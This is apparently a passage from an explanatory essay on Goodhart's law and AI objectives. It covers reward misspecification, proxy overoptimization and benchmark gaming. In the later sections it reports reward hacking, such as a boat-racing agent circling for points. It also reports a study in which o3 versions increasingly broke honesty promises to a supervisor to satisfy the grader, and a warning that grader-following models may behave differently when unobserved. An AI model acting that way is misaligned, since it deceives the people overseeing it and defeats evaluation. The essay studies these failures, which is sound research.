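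In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call Goodhart's law benign when the correlation between the measure and the goal shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising without limit. They show that this can also happen when ability and error are correlated, as long as ability varies more than error.

### When higher scores stop helping

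The benign result depends on huge errors being extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

Suppose that ten random schools out of 1,000 see the test paper in advance and score higher than all the others. An authority that picks the top 100 schools gets ninety strong ones and the ten random ones, which is a good result. If it picks only the top ten, it gets just the schools that saw the paper, which are no better than average.

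El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall when the goal has a fixed maximum and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal rises, then drops sharply, ending at the level random selection would give. With an exponential error, which has a lighter tail, the expected value rises and then levels off. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure works very well among the highest scores, because most of them come from extremely high values of the goal.

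As a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that if a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, picking anything narrower than the top 49 percent may be counterproductive. Safely picking the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, a correlation of 0.71 was enough to make even the top 0.1 percent a good choice. A high correlation across the whole population is therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to select the very top.

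Choosing by score can do worse on average than choosing at random only if the error depends on the goal. If the error is independent of the goal, a better school is always at least as likely to clear any given cut-off. Suppose the weakest schools are the ones that see the paper, since they have the most to gain from cheating. Then some of the worst schools get the top ten scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with this kind of dependence the expected value of the goal can fall without limit, even if the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

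El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user, with a measure that underestimated how addicted the user would become to what they had already seen. The measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Out of 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the highest-scoring on the measure produced a satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting would have produced 56,539. The simulation shows how badly a well-correlated measure can fail, though they don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems.

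The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call it weak when the goal stays below its maximum and strong only when the goal falls to its minimum. So the example in which ten random schools see the exam paper is strong under the 2024 definition but only weak under the 2025 one.

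Majka and El-Mhamdi also found a case where a lighter tail does more damage. In their model, large errors mostly occur where the goal is close to zero, its minimum, and a larger value of the parameter *b* makes large errors rarer. Once the cut-off score is high enough, doubling it divides the expected goal by 4 when *b* is 3 and by 16 when *b* is 5. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which candidates have the large errors, as well as how thick the tail is.

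### Whether it is a law

Goodhart and Campbell were more cautious than Muller, who writes that "anything that can be measured and rewarded will be gamed", and than the many people who quote Goodhart's law as if it were true of every measure. The mathematics supports their caution. Under very general conditions, the highest scores on an inexact measure will overstate the real values, but whether acting on the measure does any harm depends on the errors and on how people respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that pursuing a proxy harder always makes things worse.

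There are also counterexamples. Under heavy pressure to cut waiting times, some English hospitals manipulated their lists, but patients did wait less. Campbell himself thought the American cost-of-living index was relatively immune to distortion, even though it was a regular part of political decisions.

A defender of the universal version could reply that nobody in these cases pursued the target hard enough to make it backfire. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports this reply by proving that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless its designers have specified the proxy in astronomical detail. But the paper also proves that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can pursue a proxy and leave things better than they are now, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law". Hospital managers and teachers have very limited capabilities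 in this sense, so the catastrophe theorem gives little reason to expect that every school or hospital target will backfire.

Goodhart has since helped to show that some regularities can survive people's attempts to exploit them. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a formula that makes predictions about people who can manipulate its inputs. A designer who knows what manipulation costs can work out how people would respond to each possible formula and choose the one that predicts best after they respond. For some types of cost, this makes the prediction manipulation-proof.

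As Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge, in practice nobody can observe either the goal or the error directly, so a school authority can't tell from the scores alone whether it is rewarding good teaching or leaked exam papers. It needs evidence from someone who doesn't benefit from high scores. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers, and Campbell wanted governments to make this kind of independent check a permanent part of programme evaluation.

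## What the saying implies for the objectives given to AI systems

Like the school authority, AI developers often have a score they can see and a goal they can't observe directly. They train many systems by *reward*, a score that the training process pushes the system to increase. For example, a language model writes several answers to a question, and a grader scores each one. The grader may be a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. "What gets measured gets managed" is a claim about how people tend to behave in an office, but it comes close to describing this algorithm, which uses the scores to decide how to change the model.

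AI researchers usually connect objectives to Goodhart's law rather than to the saying. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) points out that deep learning turns a measure into a target by definition. One of its examples is a model that predicted strokes from medical records. Some of the best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, which don't plausibly cause strokes. The records showed who had received a stroke diagnosis rather than who had suffered a stroke, so the model had mostly learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. Although nobody had gamed the measure, the model was good at predicting diagnoses but bad at predicting strokes themselves.

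### A contract without common sense

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward to an employment contract. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because the people who draft them can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Designers of rewards have similar difficulties, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard badly specified rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

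Incomplete contracts work fairly well between people. If a contract pays a mover for each box carried across a room and a vase is in the way, the mover will walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because breaking it could bring a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries will ignore the vase. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible wouldn't always work, because the vase hardly matters if the boxes contain medical equipment that somebody needs urgently.

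A system can also score well in ways its designers did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system earned a high score by circling around the targets that gave points, without ever finishing the race.

### What happens to the attributes left out

In the multitask model of Holmström and Milgrom, paying for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more extreme result for a robot that pursues only its reward. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum. The reward increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. If the robot pursues this reward until the world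 settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. This would increase the reward, so the robot could not have finished maximizing it.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its owner gives equal weight to advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, so the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, and the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The owner rewards the system only for revenue and engagement.

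At first this helps. When all four attributes reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the reward is then only 10 and can still rise, so the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two attributes are zero. At that point the reward is at its maximum of about 14.1, and the total is also about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

The loss in this example is small because the attributes can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The conditions are that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute omitted from the objective has a low enough minimum.

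The theorems assume that the robot optimises without limit and that nobody changes the reward. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raised a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. Attributes left out of the reward also don't always get worse in training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy experiment where the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If clear explanations tend to come with correct answers, rewarding correct answers may also produce clearer explanations.

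An AI system can neglect its real goal even when the reward includes it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its goal and a small one for a step on the way. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a long time in a state that earns little, so it can get a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step. An employment office would have a similar problem if it paid its interviewers a lot for each job found and a little for each interview, but interviews were much quicker.

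### A true score that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for the same rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers often train such models against a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Finding out when this stops helping would require repeatedly asking people which answers they prefer, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

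One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score then followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where *d* measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, where the model itself changes, βd becomes β log d, and the score again rises and then falls. Larger proxies and more labels gave better results.

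Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because the true score would then keep rising, as in the example of the pupil who scored 4. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms was involved. Their gold standard was also a model, so the experiment doesn't show how far human satisfaction would have fallen.

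*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in newer methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, so the problem remained even without an explicit proxy.

Gao and colleagues could not find an equally neat rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log *M* or *K*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far developers let the model move from the original, on a scale where *K* = d². Developers should therefore let *K* grow only as fast as log *M*.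 Data also has sharply diminishing returns. By this formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the achievable gain by only about 9 percent.

### Models that follow the grader

A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models had learned about the grader.

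Researchers took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

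| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from telling it that the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made the models more honest just by discussing honesty so much.

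A similar trend appeared in morally insignificant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the grader rather than users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described a conflict only between users and leadership, the results changed little during training.

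These results make the comparison with the mover less reassuring. The robot ignores the vase because nothing in its reward refers to vases, but the late version of o3 often spelled out in its written reasoning the choice between honesty and completing the task, and still took the action it had learned the grader rewards. So understanding what people want is not enough if training has taught the model to act on something else.

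Reward hacking seems to make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, and a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. They cite two studies from 2025 in which training on overt reward hacking led to more misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

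The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment as a course project with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 results, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

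One possible explanation is the variety of tasks in training. A habit that helps with one type of coding problem earns no reward elsewhere, but working out what the grader rewards can increase reward on every task. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity can make it dominant even if it is very rare at the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, offers a framework for testing such explanations by breaking down the rise of a trait during training into the separate pressures behind it. If the explanation is right, adding more kinds of tasks to make a reward more complete could also make reward-seeking more likely.

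### Benchmarks as targets for developers

Developers also have measures to satisfy. Companies announce their models' scores on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, and customers and officials use the scores to judge progress.

Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that benchmarks become less useful over time. A question is most informative when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. It becomes less informative once every good model can answer it, it has leaked into training data, or developers have tuned their models to that type of question. Only the last is a case of a measure failing because it became a target. A benchmark that every model passes can't be used to rank them, but the models may really have the skill.

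Safety benchmarks have further weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them and finds that 81 percent test only for risks defined in advance, while 79 percent rely mainly on pass or fail rates. Such rates can hide large differences in how many requests go unrefused in use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful ones. After adjusting for how often users make such requests, the paper estimates that the model would fail to refuse about one self-harm request and seven hateful ones per 100,000 queries. The paper warns that fixed metrics encourage gaming, citing Goodhart and Campbell, but its 81 and 79 percent figures describe how the benchmarks are designed and aren't evidence that developers gamed them.

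*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that benchmark scores still carry real information. It uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a single capability number for each model and a single difficulty number for each benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, these numbers accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores. The capability numbers also closely tracked the length of the tasks that models can complete, which was measured separately.

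If developers had greatly inflated their scores on a few favourite benchmarks, those scores should stand out from the pattern, and some do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. It may mean that Anthropic worked harder on coding and its models became better at it, which would fit the saying rather than Goodhart's law. The method also could not detect inflation that affected all models and benchmarks equally.

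### Remedies, and whether Ridgway's objections apply

Ridgway wrote about people, who can resent a score or compete over it, so his objections apply to AI training only by analogy. He objected that when several measures are used, somebody still has to balance them, and this objection is stronger for AI training. A developer might reward a coding model for passing tests, writing readable code and reporting honestly on its work. A plant manager with three measures can balance them case by case, but a standard training algorithm needs a single number for each answer. The developer therefore has to choose the weights in advance, which combines the rewards into what Ridgway called a composite.

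Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics without reducing them to a single score. They mention the law firm Clifford Chance, which began basing bonuses on seven criteria, including mentoring and integrity, instead of billable hours. Partners can discuss a lawyer who does well on four of the seven. People can discuss a model's results in the same way when they decide whether to release it, but they can't do this for every answer it gives in training.

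Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers weighted sums, so changing the weights doesn't protect anything the reward omits. Adding attributes to the reward can still help. If the website's owner also rewards diversity, the final total is about 17.3, up from 16 at the start, although well-being still falls to zero. The antagonism that a composite score caused between Air Force crews has no obvious counterpart when a developer trains a single model.

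Another option is to put less pressure on the system to maximise its reward. Drawing on Holmström and Milgrom, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could give it, because considerate driving is hard to reward. Developers can also stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping early. They could see where the gold score peaked, but a developer without a gold standard has to estimate that point.

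Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prefer to let people change the reward as the world changes. In the website example, the owner would reward revenue and engagement while these are scarce, and stop the system when all four attributes reach 5. Their proof that this helps assumes that the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for people to respond. It also assumes that the owner can tell how well the community is doing, which was the hardest thing to measure, so Ridgway's objection applies here too.

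Tests kept out of training resemble the one composite measure that Ridgway reported no problems with, a ranking of companies by an institute that did not employ the people it ranked. If a test has no effect on the reward, training can't directly push the model to exploit the test's flaws. Esposito and Zhang propose protected, independently controlled pools of questions that are regularly replaced, with public rules for running the tests. The protection weakens if developers repeatedly choose whichever version of a model scores best, because selection also makes a measure a target. Secrecy is also not enough if, as Højmark and colleagues warn may happen, a model that follows graders does well on tests of its behaviour but behaves differently when nobody is grading it.

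Human judgement can catch problems that a score misses, such as when someone notices that a colonoscopy is a strange predictor of stroke. But when people's preferences train a reward model, their judgement becomes another measure, with the weaknesses that Gao and colleagues found. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026) adds that people can't argue with a reward model as they could with the schoolteachers and editors who used to judge language. This is a reason to use some human judgement for checking results rather than producing the reward, and Thomas and Uminsky want those checks to include the people whom a system affects. The main limit is the supply of qualified people. Esposito and Zhang argue that very few experts can write questions hard enough for the best models, and the software company that doubled its output with AI had already run short of people to review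 the code.
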